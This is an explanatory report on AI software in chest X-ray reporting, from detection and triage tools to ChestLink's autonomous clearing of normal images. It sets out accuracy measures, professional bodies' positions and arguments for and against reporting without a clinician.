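# Clinician-Reviewed and Autonomous AI for Chest X-Ray Reporting

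## How a chest X-ray is reported and where software can act

A chest X-ray is a flat greyscale picture of the heart, lungs and ribs. Doctors ask for one when a patient has a lasting cough, breathlessness or chest pain, and hospital staff use it to check the position of a tube or pacemaker wire. Hospitals in England take nearly 7 million a year (Royal College of Radiologists, 2023, *Standards for the education, training and preceptorship of reporting practitioners*). That is very roughly one in seven of all imaging tests in the country, which totalled 50.8 million in the year to March 2026 (NHS England, 2026, *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release*).

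Each chest X-ray needs a written interpretation, called the report, which goes into the patient's record and guides treatment. Normally a named clinician accepts the report as final and takes responsibility for it, which is called sign-off. Companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) software that does parts of this work. Almost all of it marks possible abnormalities, takes measurements, drafts text or reorders the worklist (the queue of unread X-rays), and leaves the final report to a clinician. A few products issue the final report themselves on X-rays they class as normal, without a clinician looking at the image. Whether that is safe depends a good deal on what else happens to the X-ray in the hospital.

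### From request to treatment

This section describes the British pathway, which the Royal College of Radiologists set out step by step in *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025), partly because hospitals and software vendors were using different names for the same stages.

Suppose a 64-year-old smoker sees his general practitioner (GP) about a cough that has lasted six weeks. The GP requests a chest X-ray, as GPs in England did 172,000 times in March 2026, and writes down his history and the clinical question. UK law then requires a human to justify the exposure by weighing its likely benefit against the radiation.

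A radiographer, the professional who operates the X-ray machine, confirms the man's identity, takes the picture and immediately checks that it is good enough for a diagnosis. If the radiographer suspects something critical, they alert a clinician right away. The picture goes to the hospital's image archive, and an entry appears on a worklist.

How long it stays there depends on who asked for it and how urgently. NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times* (2023) sets limits of 12 hours for emergency patients (ideally under four during the working day), three days for patients on the fast cancer pathway, seven days for urgent GP requests and 28 days for routine ones. The man with the cough could wait three days or four weeks, depending on how the GP classed the request.

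Eventually a reader opens the X-ray beside any older X-rays and reports, and dictates a report that describes the findings, names the likely diagnoses and advises what to do next. The reader is often a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in imaging, but may be a reporting radiographer, who has postgraduate training in reporting. Under the 2023 standards, trainees in chest X-ray reporting sit an examination of 100 cases, about 70 of them abnormal, with a pass mark of 90%. After qualifying, they report at least 400 consecutive X-rays, which a supervisor also reports, and must again get 90% right. According to *A survey of the NHS reporting radiographer workforce in England*, NHS England wants radiographers to report half of all X-rays, but nobody keeps a national register of reporting radiographers.

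Sign-off turns the text into the final report. Hospitals call a report at this stage verified, authorised or signed off, though the Royal College of Radiologists would prefer them all to use "completed". Under its *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), the report should include the author's name, job title and registration number. The report then goes back to the GP, who is responsible for reviewing it, acting on it and telling the patient. If the reader has seen a suspicious shadow, the GP or the hospital arranges a CT scan, and treatment follows.

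In an emergency department, the doctor treating a patient with chest pain usually looks at the X-ray within minutes and acts on that reading before a radiologist reports it. The Royal College of Radiologists treats this as a process running in parallel with radiology reporting. According to *Radiographer Preliminary Image Evaluation Accuracy in Interpreting Paediatric Trauma Radiographs*, a paper on injured children, the radiologist's report is often missing when emergency staff have to decide on treatment. The background figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* put clinically significant differences between emergency doctors and radiologists at 1% to 2% of chest X-rays. So in emergency care the report often works as a check on a decision already made, and the hospital may have to call a patient back. For the man with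 the cough, nobody has made a decision yet, and the reader on the worklist is normally the only person who searches his X-ray for disease.

Some X-rays never reach a radiology reader. Hospitals may leave certain images to the referring clinician, such as an orthopaedic surgeon, who records an interpretation in the patient's notes. NHS England allows departments to issue a "standard automated report" where they have agreed that no formal report is needed. This is stock text that closes the entry and does not involve AI reading the image.

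### Five kinds of software on that path

Software that interprets the X-ray acts after the radiographer has sent the image to the archive. It may add a labelled image beside the original, move the X-ray to a new position on the worklist, or produce a block of text or a finished report. To compare these outputs, suppose that the man's X-ray shows a small early cancer partly hidden behind a rib.

Detection software marks possible abnormalities on the image, for example with a box or a coloured patch, for the person reading the X-ray to see. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) limits this type of device to directing a clinician's attention to parts of an image. Its makers may not intend it to replace a radiologist's review, to triage or to recommend a diagnosis. If the software leaves the man's cancer unmarked, the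 reader can still search the whole image and may find it. The danger is that the reader takes the missing mark as reassurance and searches less carefully. A false mark takes the reader a few seconds to dismiss, or leads to an unneeded CT scan if the reader believes it.

Diagnosis-scoring software rates a finding. The US definition, in the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, covers software that helps to characterise lesions as suspicious for cancer. The reader again sees the output, which might be "82 out of 100" beside the shadow. The errors have different effects, though, because the reader has generally noticed the shadow already. A wrongly low score can lead a reader to drop a correct suspicion, and a wrongly high one can lead to a scan or a biopsy for a patient with an old scar. Many products now combine marks with scores. Carey's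 *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software* quotes the FDA's 2025 definition of the combined type, which covers single devices that detect, locate and characterise a finding.

Triage software changes when somebody reads the X-ray. It flags images that look urgent, either by alerting particular clinicians or by moving the images up the worklist. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) limits this type of software to that role, so it does not mark images or remove cases from the queue, and ordinary reading remains the default for every image. According to the order, a missed urgent finding may delay treatment, and a false alarm moves another patient's X-ray down the list.

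The second effect is that patients whose X-rays are not flagged can wait longer. If the man's X-ray is fourth in a list of ten and the software flags two behind it but not his, he drops to sixth and waits longer than he would have without the software. If every X-ray takes the same time to read, the average wait across the ten patients stays the same, because reordering the list does not make reading any faster. But triage can give the shorter waits to the patients who most need them, and simulations suggest the gain is large. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites one in which AI prioritisation cut the average reporting delay for critical chest X-ray findings from 11.2 days to 2.7. In another, the average for urgent findings such as a collapsed lung fell from 80.1 minutes to 35.6, but the longest waits could grow unless the hospital built in a safeguard.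 A natural safeguard is a cap on how long any X-ray can wait.

Drafting software works at the dictation step, writing report text for a radiologist to check, edit and sign before anyone else sees it. A false alarm is a sentence describing something that isn't in the image, so the radiologist can compare it with the image and delete it. A miss is harder to catch because the draft contains nothing to check. The radiologist will notice a missed cancer only by searching the image as if the draft did not exist. The Royal College of Radiologists requires a named human author to review, verify and approve anything AI contributes to a report, and warns against AI-generated formats that imply a level of scrutiny that did not take place.

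The safety of a draft also depends on who receives it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* proposes AI-generated readings for emergency departments that have no radiologist on site or none at night. An emergency doctor there may receive the same text a radiologist would, but decides on treatment before any radiologist checks it.

In autonomous reporting, the software sends a final report to the referring doctor without any clinician in radiology reading the X-ray. Current products do this only for normal results. Oxipit, the Lithuanian maker of ChestLink, says its product clears X-rays that score as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to the hospital's radiologist. If the software does not clear a normal X-ray, the X-ray stays on the worklist, where it would have been anyway, and the hospital saves less work. Nash,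 Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, think a large number of these false positives may also bias the radiologists who read them and lead to needless tests. This concern is reasonable wherever radiologists know that the software has already removed the clearly normal X-rays, because an X-ray's presence on the list then suggests a problem.

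If triage software fails to flag the man's cancer, his X-ray stays on the worklist and a person will still read it, perhaps weeks later than it should have been read. The harm is a delay, which can be serious. If an autonomous reporter clears the same X-ray, no person is due to read it. The GP receives a normal report, probably tells the man that his lungs look clear, and has less reason than before to send him for anything else.

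The cancer could still be found. The GP might distrust the result, and Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray. In the workflow they propose, clinicians can ask for a radiologist's review, and radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. But a hospital that re-reads one cleared X-ray in twenty will, on average, find at most one in twenty of the misses. Emergency patients are better protected because the treating doctor has usually looked at the X-ray too. In this respect, the same software with the same number of errors is riskier for GP referrals than in an emergency department where doctors can read X-rays well.

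### Billing categories and "decision support"

One published scale of autonomy comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the CPT codes US doctors use to bill for their services. The scale sorts AI-based services into three categories. Applicants for new codes have used it since 2021, when only one AI-classified code existed. The AMA had accepted 43 by mid-2026, according to its *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, and in May 2026 it tightened the definitions because applicants had trouble telling the lower two categories apart.

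Under the AMA's revised *CPT Appendix S*, software is assistive when it supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a score or classification or drawing conclusions, so a physician or other qualified professional must interpret and report. It is augmentative when it derives a number or category that means something beyond the raw measurements, such as a risk score, but does not interpret the data independently. It is autonomous when it interprets the data without a clinician's involvement. Autonomous software has three levels. At Level I, a physician decides whether to follow the software's recommendation. At Level II, the software acts unless a physician stops it in time. At Level III, it acts immediately and continues until a physician intervenes.

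Detection marks fit the assistive category and cancer scores the augmentative one. Draft reports are harder to classify because they contain an interpretation, which the assistive and augmentative definitions exclude. A literal reading would put them at autonomous Level I, even though a radiologist checks and signs every word. A final normal report that no radiologist has seen might also be Level I, on the argument that the GP still decides what to do about it. The AMA designed its scale to describe services in a code book and based it on the software's output, so the category does not show whether a clinician has looked at the X-ray.

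"Decision support" is an even less specific term. Radiologists use it for marks on an image and for confidence scores, as in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. The Royal College of Radiologists also uses it for software that helps a GP choose the right test, before any image is taken. In all these uses a person makes the decision, but the label doesn't specify how much that person still does. It covers both a radiologist who reads the image first and then consults the marks, and one who glances at a score and agrees with it. It is more useful to ask whether a clinician reads the image at all, and whether that happens before or after the software's output appears.

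### Accuracy measures and thresholds

Most of these products first score each X-ray, or each spot on it, for how likely it is to be abnormal. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and the software treats scores above it as abnormal and scores below it as normal. Four measures describe how well the results match the truth.

Suppose that GPs send 1,000 people for chest X-rays and that 200 of the pictures are abnormal. The proportion is plausible, since Oxipit puts the share without abnormalities in primary care at up to 80%. An autonomous reporter set to clear only high-confidence normals might sort them like this:

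| | Truly abnormal | Truly normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software keeps for a clinician | 198 | 480 | 678 |
| Software clears as normal | 2 | 320 | 322 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software classes as abnormal, here 198 of 200, or 99%. Specificity is the share of normal X-rays that it classes as normal, 320 of 800, or 40%. Both measures group X-rays by whether they are truly normal or abnormal, which a GP reading a report does not know. The GP needs the negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared X-rays that really are normal, 320 of 322, or 99.4%. The positive predictive value is the share of X-rays classed as abnormal that really are abnormal, 198 of 678, or 29%.

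Predictive values change with the patients even when the software does not. Move the same product to a hospital ward where 600 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal. It now misses six of the 600 and clears 160 of the 400 normals, so 6 of its 166 normal reports are wrong. That is about one in 28, against one in 161 among the GP patients. In general, if p is the share of X-rays that are abnormal,

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − p) ÷ [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p].

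A poor product can also have a high negative predictive value. Clearing X-rays at random from the GP pile would give a value of 80%, and if only 20 in 1,000 were abnormal, random clearing would reach 98%. The figure means little unless we know how common disease was among the patients tested.

A hospital or manufacturer can change the threshold without changing the model. Abnormal X-rays tend to score higher than normal ones, but no threshold separates the two groups cleanly, because a faint cancer can look like a blood vessel crossing a rib. Raising the threshold lets the software clear more X-rays, and some of the additional ones will be abnormal. Suppose a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 95% and raises specificity to 70%. The software now clears 570 of the 1,000 GP X-rays instead of 322, but it misses 10 abnormal ones instead of two. Eight of the 248 newly cleared X-rays are abnormal,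 or one in 31, compared with one in 57 among all the cleared X-rays. The last X-rays added by raising the threshold are therefore the most likely to be abnormal.

A threshold strict enough to miss very few abnormal X-rays also leaves many normal ones for a person to read. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which thresholds chosen for autonomous reporting gave sensitivities above 99% and specificities between 28% and 67%. At those specificities, software would clear between 224 and 536 of the 800 normal X-rays in the table. The studies differed in their patients and definitions, so the threshold explains only part of the variation in specificity. A manufacturer of triage software would probably accept more misses to reduce false alarms at the top of the list, because a person will read the missed X-rays anyway.

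Every figure of this kind also depends on which X-rays someone decided to count as truly normal. Radiologists disagree about faint findings, and Nash and colleagues note that the profession has no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. One study they describe counted an X-ray as normal only if it showed no chronic changes or anatomical variants, and put those with minor or insignificant findings in a separate class, "unremarkable". Under that strict definition, a 75-year-old woman's X-ray showing a healed rib fracture is not normal, but it would be under a looser definition that allows minor findings. Software that clears her X-ray makes an error only under the strict definition, so two products that behave identically can have different reported sensitivities.

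## The case for a clinician behind every report

In February 2020 the FDA held a workshop on AI in medical imaging, where several researchers and developers suggested ways for the agency to authorise software that works without a radiologist. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) replied with a joint letter asking the agency to wait for more rigorous testing and surveillance (Oakes, 2020, *Radiologists to FDA*).

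Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that the letter from the two bodies' chairs, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty, counted software that identifies normal examinations as autonomous. Oxipit now sells this kind of product. The chairs argued that if the aim is to take physicians out of reading images, the public needs assurance that the software is as safe and effective as the physicians it replaces, including at using the patient's context and noticing findings nobody had asked about. "We believe this level of safety is a long way off," they wrote. They wanted the FDA not to create an approval route for autonomous AI until the AI already on sale was more widely used and had proved itself under supervision.

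Fleishon and Haffty welcomed some software that acts alone, such as algorithms that look for undiagnosed chronic disease, like emphysema or osteoporosis, in patients scanned for other reasons and send the result straight to the care team. Radiologists often see these conditions, but their remarks get buried in the report. This software adds to a reading that a radiologist does anyway, so if it misses the osteoporosis, the patient is no worse off than before, which is not true of software that replaces the reading.

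### How far the societies have moved

By January 2024 both bodies had endorsed a less absolute position. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, written on behalf of the ACR, RSNA and the Canadian, European, and Australian and New Zealand societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) treated autonomous AI as something hospitals might one day use. They said it would need strict performance standards with continuous testing, staff who know how the software tends to fail, a quick way to switch it off, and actions that people can identify and trace. They also acknowledged that systems for continuously monitoring accuracy were not yet mature, so a hospital could hardly have met these conditions at the time.

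One of the five signatories, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR), soon took a harder line. In August 2024, its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) supported keeping a human in the loop. A month later, RANZCR (2024) told its members that professionals must stay involved in decisions however advanced the AI becomes, so no level of performance would qualify software to work alone. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), called autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" but accepted that it could in time play a greater role in diagnosis. The college holds that regulators should demand more evidence for tools that do more on their own.

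In May 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, guidance for radiology practices written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). It defines the proper user of imaging AI as a licensed practitioner who could interpret the images without it, a definition the ACR had also pressed on the FDA in its *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition*. The ACR recommends against sending AI output to anyone, or storing it permanently, unless such a practitioner has incorporated it into the ordinary report. Few GPs would fit the definition, so a practice that follows this advice cannot let software send them normal reports. The advice isn't binding, though. The ACR describes its practice parameters as educational tools and accepts that a conscientious practitioner may depart from them.

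The American position has therefore softened on whether software could ever report alone, but has hardly changed on what hospitals should do now. The ACR still called autonomous systems "hypothetical" in its 2025 *ACR Response to OSTP RFI on AI Regulatory Reforms*, a submission to the White House science office. It has put its effort into supervising assistive software, and in December 2026 it launched an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). Ten pilot sites will begin in 2027 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2026).

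### Accuracy in a new hospital

Software learns from X-rays from particular machines and patients. Another hospital may use a different machine, or settings that produce grainier images, which can shift the software's scores. If all the scores drop slightly, the software wrongly clears more abnormal X-rays, just as it would if someone had raised the threshold.

Fleishon and Haffty based much of their case on the variety of imaging equipment and protocols, and on the lack of any mechanism for ensuring that an algorithm keeps performing over time. Brady and colleagues told hospitals to expect an unchanging model to become less accurate as machines, their software and the local population change. Nash and colleagues added that some studies have found AI to be less sensitive in patients from minority ethnic groups. If a radiologist reads every X-ray, a drop in the software's accuracy does less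 harm, because the software's answer is not final.

A hospital can deal with much of this by testing the software on its own old X-rays, or in a silent trial on live ones, and not using it if it performs poorly. The ACR already asks practices to locally test every AI product they adopt, watch for declining performance, and define in advance when they would stop using it. For autonomous software, Brady and colleagues also suggest checking whether each image resembles those the software learned from. An X-ray that fails the check could go to a person.

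Warren Gefter, a retired head of chest radiology at the University of Pennsylvania, argued against autonomous reading in a debate at RSNA's 2025 meeting. Even so, Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, he said AI does well at narrow tasks such as identifying X-rays that are normal or show nothing needing action. His main objection was that current AI is not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to interpret chest X-rays alone. He added that autonomy would require reliable, real-time detection of declining performance, which does not exist. The worry about new hospitals is thus a good reason to test at every site and to keep testing, but it supports having a clinician read every X-ray only while the testing is poor.

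### The clinical question

A GP who requests an X-ray wants to know what is wrong with the patient, and the image gives only part of the answer. In its 2026 draft *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, the Royal College of Radiologists notes that human readers also consider symptoms, earlier images, blood tests and tissue results. They use these to suggest a diagnosis, name alternatives and recommend the next step.

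Earlier images can change what a shadow means. A small shadow that looked identical six years ago is probably a scar, but one that was absent last year may need a CT scan. After an operation, the reader has to distinguish expected changes from those that need urgent treatment. Sometimes the patient's history matters more than the image. If the 64-year-old smoker with the six-week cough has also lost weight, a good reader can advise a CT scan even when his X-ray looks normal, because a chest X-ray can miss a cancer. Software that looks only at the image would give him the same normal report as a healthy 25-year-old who needs an X-ray for a visa.

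Saurabh Jha, Gefter's opponent in the debate, thinks this is too much to expect from a chest X-ray. He called it "a data point", comparable to a white blood cell count, which laboratories issue without a pathologist confirming each number. In his view, the doctor who ordered the test interprets it alongside the patient's other information. For portable X-rays, which hospital staff usually take at the bedside, Jha would have the software report only three things: the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs hold more or less air than before, and whether there is a pneumothorax (air leaking around the lung).

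Jha's argument is strong on a ward, where the treating team knows the patient and sees the X-ray. It also has some force in general practice, because the GP took the smoker's history and can order a CT scan whatever the report says, while the radiologist may have only two lines on a request form. A hospital could also send every request that mentions weight loss or coughing up blood to a human reader. None of this replaces the comparison with earlier images, which the GP usually can't make. The analogy with blood tests is also imperfect, because a laboratory can check its machine against a sample of known value, while radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray.

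In an informal RSNA poll, 68.4% of the radiologists who responded agreed with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. The poll was about fully autonomous interpretation, including of abnormal X-rays, so it is a poor guide to opinion on software that clears only normal ones.

### A person who answers for the result

When a clinician signs a report, the GP has someone to call and the patient has someone to hold accountable. Signing may also make the clinician read the X-ray more carefully. The Royal College of Radiologists says in the same draft that radiologists will keep legal responsibility for interpretation whether or not they used AI, and the ACR assigns responsibility for AI-assisted care to practices and their physicians. Nash and colleagues note that manufacturers' instructions typically make the professional using the device responsible for the resulting decisions, a rule that is hard to apply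 when no professional has used it.

The person who signs the report also has to be competent. AuntMinnieEurope reported that at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, a speaker named Gleeson warned about people outside radiology using AI to report X-rays without any national training body, examination or audit. His warning also applies to assistive software, because an unqualified person who signs whatever the software produces adds little beyond a signature.

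The law could make a company or a hospital answerable instead, and the Royal College of Radiologists records proposals to make the manufacturer solely liable when its software works alone. A more practical difficulty is that nobody is responsible for what an X-ray shows until somebody reads it. NHS England allows up to 28 days for a routine GP request. Nash and colleagues give an estimate of 330,000 X-rays in the UK waiting more than 30 days, though one of their two sources is a 2015 workforce census, so the number may be out of date. If the smoker's X-ray is among them, a rule that a radiologist must eventually sign the report does not help him.

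Supporters of clinician review for every report can answer that triage software moves urgent X-rays up the list while a human still reads each one. The simulations described earlier suggest this greatly shortens the wait for critical findings. But triage does not reduce the number of X-rays to read, and assistive AI has not clearly reduced workload either. The college reports that 56% of UK radiology departments saw no effect on workload from using AI and 37% saw an increase. Where the queue is long, autonomous reporting should be compared with a human reading several weeks later.

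### Finding the software's mistakes

Brady and colleagues observe that almost all approved AI supports a radiologist, so the user typically notices a failure before the report is final and treatment begins. Hospitals also use radiologists' reports to monitor the software, and a widening gap between its output and the reports is a warning sign. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has built a national registry, Assess-AI, on this principle. The ACR says the registry extracts findings from radiology reports and measures how often the AI agreed with them. It already covers pneumothorax and badly placed tubes.

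Autonomous reporting removes the radiologist's report for the X-rays on which a miss matters most. Nash and colleagues acknowledge that traditional audits of discrepancies would no longer be possible, so they want radiologists to re-read a sample. Suppose the 1,000 GP X-rays in the earlier table are one month's work, with 322 cleared and two of those cleared wrongly. Radiologists who re-read one cleared X-ray in twenty would find a miss about once every ten months. If a new X-ray machine doubled the number of misses, they would find one about every five months, and would need years to be confident that anything had changed. Radiologists who read all 322 and caught every error would see misses rise from two a month to four.

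That assumption is generous to radiologists, who miss findings too. The pass mark for the British chest X-ray reporting examination is 90%, so a qualified reader may still have got one case in ten wrong. Danish researchers took human error into account when they tested software on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. According to RSNA, they wanted to know how many unremarkable X-rays AI could clear without increasing diagnostic errors, so existing human performance was the standard. Radiologists may also miss the software's errors. Brady and colleagues warn that readers who find the AI right most of the time may stop checking it, and that heavy workloads can make this worse.

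Gefter answers that radiologists and AI make different kinds of mistakes, so each can compensate for the other. This is probably the best argument for keeping both, but it requires a radiologist who examines the image properly. A hospital might learn more from a few hundred careful re-readings by radiologists who haven't seen the software's answer than from thousands of quick ones done with that answer on the screen. The hospital would need a much larger sample than one in twenty.

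### What patients and the public want

Nash and colleagues write that 80% of respondents to a Royal College of Radiologists survey supported AI in radiology and only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. Both figures are genuine, but their reference leads to an unrelated American journal article from 2023. The survey came later. The polling company J.L. Partners questioned 1,021 adults in Great Britain online in December 2024, and the results appear in the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). The respondents were members of the public, who had not necessarily had an X-ray, and they chose the statement closest to their view:

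| Statement | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| A radiologist examines the scan, with AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently and a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| AI works independently, without radiologists' input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The 80% is the sum of the three answers that involve AI, so it includes the 5% who would leave radiologists out. The 36% are harder to interpret, because a doctor who checks "afterwards" could be signing each report before it goes out or reviewing it a week after the GP has acted on it. The statements also didn't describe software that clears only the most obviously normal X-rays and passes the rest to a radiologist, or offer a choice between a software report today and a human one in four weeks. The poll shows that few people want AI to replace radiologists outright, but not how people would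 regard a product like ChestLink.

People who use hospitals more are warier of AI in healthcare. Among respondents with a long-term health condition, 32% were comfortable with it and 34% were uncomfortable. Among those who considered themselves healthy, 41% were comfortable and 28% were uncomfortable.

Patients have expressed similar views in surveys. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* describes a questionnaire completed by 162 people attending one hospital network for outpatient imaging. Of these, 78% thought AI in healthcare would be useful and 71% felt that doctors should be responsible for decisions involving it. Respondents strongly opposed AI making decisions on its own. In a larger Irish survey that Silverberg covered for RSNA's *Daily Bulletin*, patients were generally positive about AI but overwhelmingly wanted radiologists to stay closely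 involved in interpreting their images.

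## The case for software that reports normal X-rays alone

Hospitals are testing a narrower proposal than the one Gefter and Jha debated, in which software clears only the high-confidence normal X-rays. According to Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a commentary by a medical software consultancy, Nicola Strickland, a former president of the Royal College of Radiologists, often said this was a job where AI could particularly help the NHS. Her reasoning is that if many X-rays are normal and there are too few people to read them, patients with a disease are waiting behind healthy people.

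### How many X-rays software could clear

AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* previewed a British study of 82,761 chest X-rays from inpatients and outpatients. Clinicians had reported 37,048 of them, or 45%, as normal. At Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, the share is about half.

Software can't clear all of these, because many normal X-rays score too close to the threshold. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Six of them show how much the share depends on who is having the X-ray:

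| People having X-rays | Number of X-rays | Share the software cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% |
| General population, Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% |
| General population, South Korea | 5,887 | 42.9% |
| GP and hospital patients, East Kent | 993 | 39.3% |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% |
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% |

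The Danish figure comes from the counts in the review (130 X-rays cleared out of 1,529). The review lists 28%, the share of normal X-rays that the software cleared. It also gives a "weighted average" of 42.3%, but this is the unweighted average of its twelve datasets, so one with 810 X-rays counts as much as one with 1.3 million. Six of the eight hospital datasets fall between 8.5% and 30%, which is a better range for a hospital to plan on.

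Software can also clear a high share of X-rays because its threshold is loose. In an Indian study, software cleared 99.8% of X-rays but missed a third of the abnormal ones.

Vasilev and colleagues, who work for Moscow's health department and ran the Moscow study, conclude that the software is ready for clinical use. They also think abnormal X-rays are easier to miss in screening programmes, where only 1% to 20% of X-rays are abnormal, because a radiologist spends most of the day confirming that nothing is wrong.

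### Too few readers and late reports

Nash and colleagues begin their case with the UK's shortage of radiologists, which the Royal College of Radiologists put at 30% in February 2025 and expected to reach 40% by 2028. The college's newer *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports a shortfall of 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants, which the college expects to reach 40% by 2030. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans has grown by 5.9% a year, while the workforce that interprets them has grown by 3.9% a year.

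Complex scans are mainly CT and MRI, so it's unclear how far help with chest X-rays would relieve the shortage. Nash and colleagues say chest X-rays make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, but they are about one in seven in the English figures given earlier. An Oxipit case study on Leiden gives 22 million chest X-rays a year for England and Wales, about three times the Royal College of Radiologists' figure for England. The Oxipit figure probably includes X-rays of every part of the body.

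Oxipit says that ChestLink could report 15% to 40% of a department's chest X-rays, which in England would be 1 million to 2.8 million a year. At three to four minutes each, the reading time given in the Leiden case study, this would save roughly 60,000 to 160,000 hours, or the work of about 40 to 100 people reading full time. The true figure is probably lower, since normal X-rays tend to be quicker to read than abnormal ones, and some of the time saved would be reporting radiographers' rather than consultants'. The saving is small compared with the UK's shortfall of more than 2,300 consultants.

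The argument from delay is stronger. Suppose a department receives 1,000 chest X-rays a week and has the staff to read 900. Its backlog grows by 100 a week, and triage software can only change who waits longest. If autonomous software clears 322, as in the GP example earlier, 678 are left for people to read. Staff could then read an extra 222 a week and work through a backlog of 5,000 in about five months. Clearing can therefore shorten the wait for the 64-year-old smoker even though software never reports his X-ray, as long as the hospital doesn't move its X-ray readers to CT.

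The length of current waits is less certain than advocates suggest. Nash and colleagues' figure of 330,000 X-rays waiting over 30 days may be out of date, and more recent figures combine all types of imaging. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR response to NHSE data release on diagnostic imaging times*, almost 750,000 people in England waited a month or more for results in 2023. Of these, 345,000 were waiting for complex scans, which leaves about 400,000 waiting for simpler tests such as X-rays and ultrasound. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* puts the total for 2025 at nearly one million. For chest X-rays alone, Kumar, Patel, Robert and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, quote NHS statistics showing that hospitals reported only 22% to 26% on the day of the test.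 Most of the rest may still have met the NHS limits.

Some of these delays harm patients. In the 2025 census, 80% of the doctors who run radiology departments had seen patients get worse because of delays caused by staff shortages, though the question covered all of radiology. The college's remedy is to train more radiologists. It also wants more investment in AI, but mainly in administrative tools, because only one department in five says AI has reduced its workload. Supporters of autonomous reporting can reply that nearly all of those departments use assistive software, which still leaves every X-ray for a person to read.

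### How ChestLink works

Hardian Health quotes ChestLink's intended use, which is the manufacturer's formal statement of what the device is for. Under that statement, if the software finds with enough confidence that an X-ray shows nothing a doctor would need to act on, it generates a report and no radiologist reports the X-ray. Otherwise, the X-ray goes to a radiologist as usual. Oxipit markets ChestLink as fully autonomous, but Hardian Health prefers to call it partially autonomous because it issues only normal reports.

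The wording matters for X-rays like the one of the 75-year-old woman with the healed rib fracture. ChestLink's intended use refers to "actionable radiological findings", and a healed fracture normally needs no action, so the software could clear her X-ray. Oxipit's product page says that ChestLink reports X-rays with "no abnormality", and by that description it should leave hers for a radiologist. A hospital would need to decide which description applies before counting the software's mistakes. Soon after ChestLink received its CE mark in 2022, Hardian Health also found no public statement of whether it was meant for outpatients, emergency patients or both.

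Oxipit introduces ChestLink to a hospital in three stages. In the first, the software analyses the hospital's past X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, alongside the radiologists' reports to estimate how many X-rays it could clear there. Staff also review each possible miss, where the software would have cleared an X-ray that a radiologist had reported as abnormal. A mismatch with the hospital's machines should show up at this stage, before any patient is affected.

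In the second stage, ChestLink runs in the background on new X-rays while radiologists report all of them as before. Oxipit and the hospital examine each case where the software's result differs from the radiologist's report. ChestLink sends out reports on its own only in the third stage. The audits continue, and a dashboard lets the hospital trace every X-ray the software has reported.

The first stage provides much of the evidence because serious misses are rare and measuring their rate takes many X-rays. If a hospital checks 3,000 cleared X-rays and finds no misses, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000 (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number checked). Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and Oxipit's case study says ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of them. Leiden would need most of a year of background running to collect 3,000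 cleared X-rays, but it already has thousands of old ones. Old reports contain errors, though. If a radiologist missed a small cancer in 2023 and the software misses it too, their results agree and nobody checks the X-ray again.

Before certification, ChestLink also ran under supervision at several pilot sites for more than a year and processed over 500,000 X-rays, according to company figures reported in *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*.

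### Where it works alone

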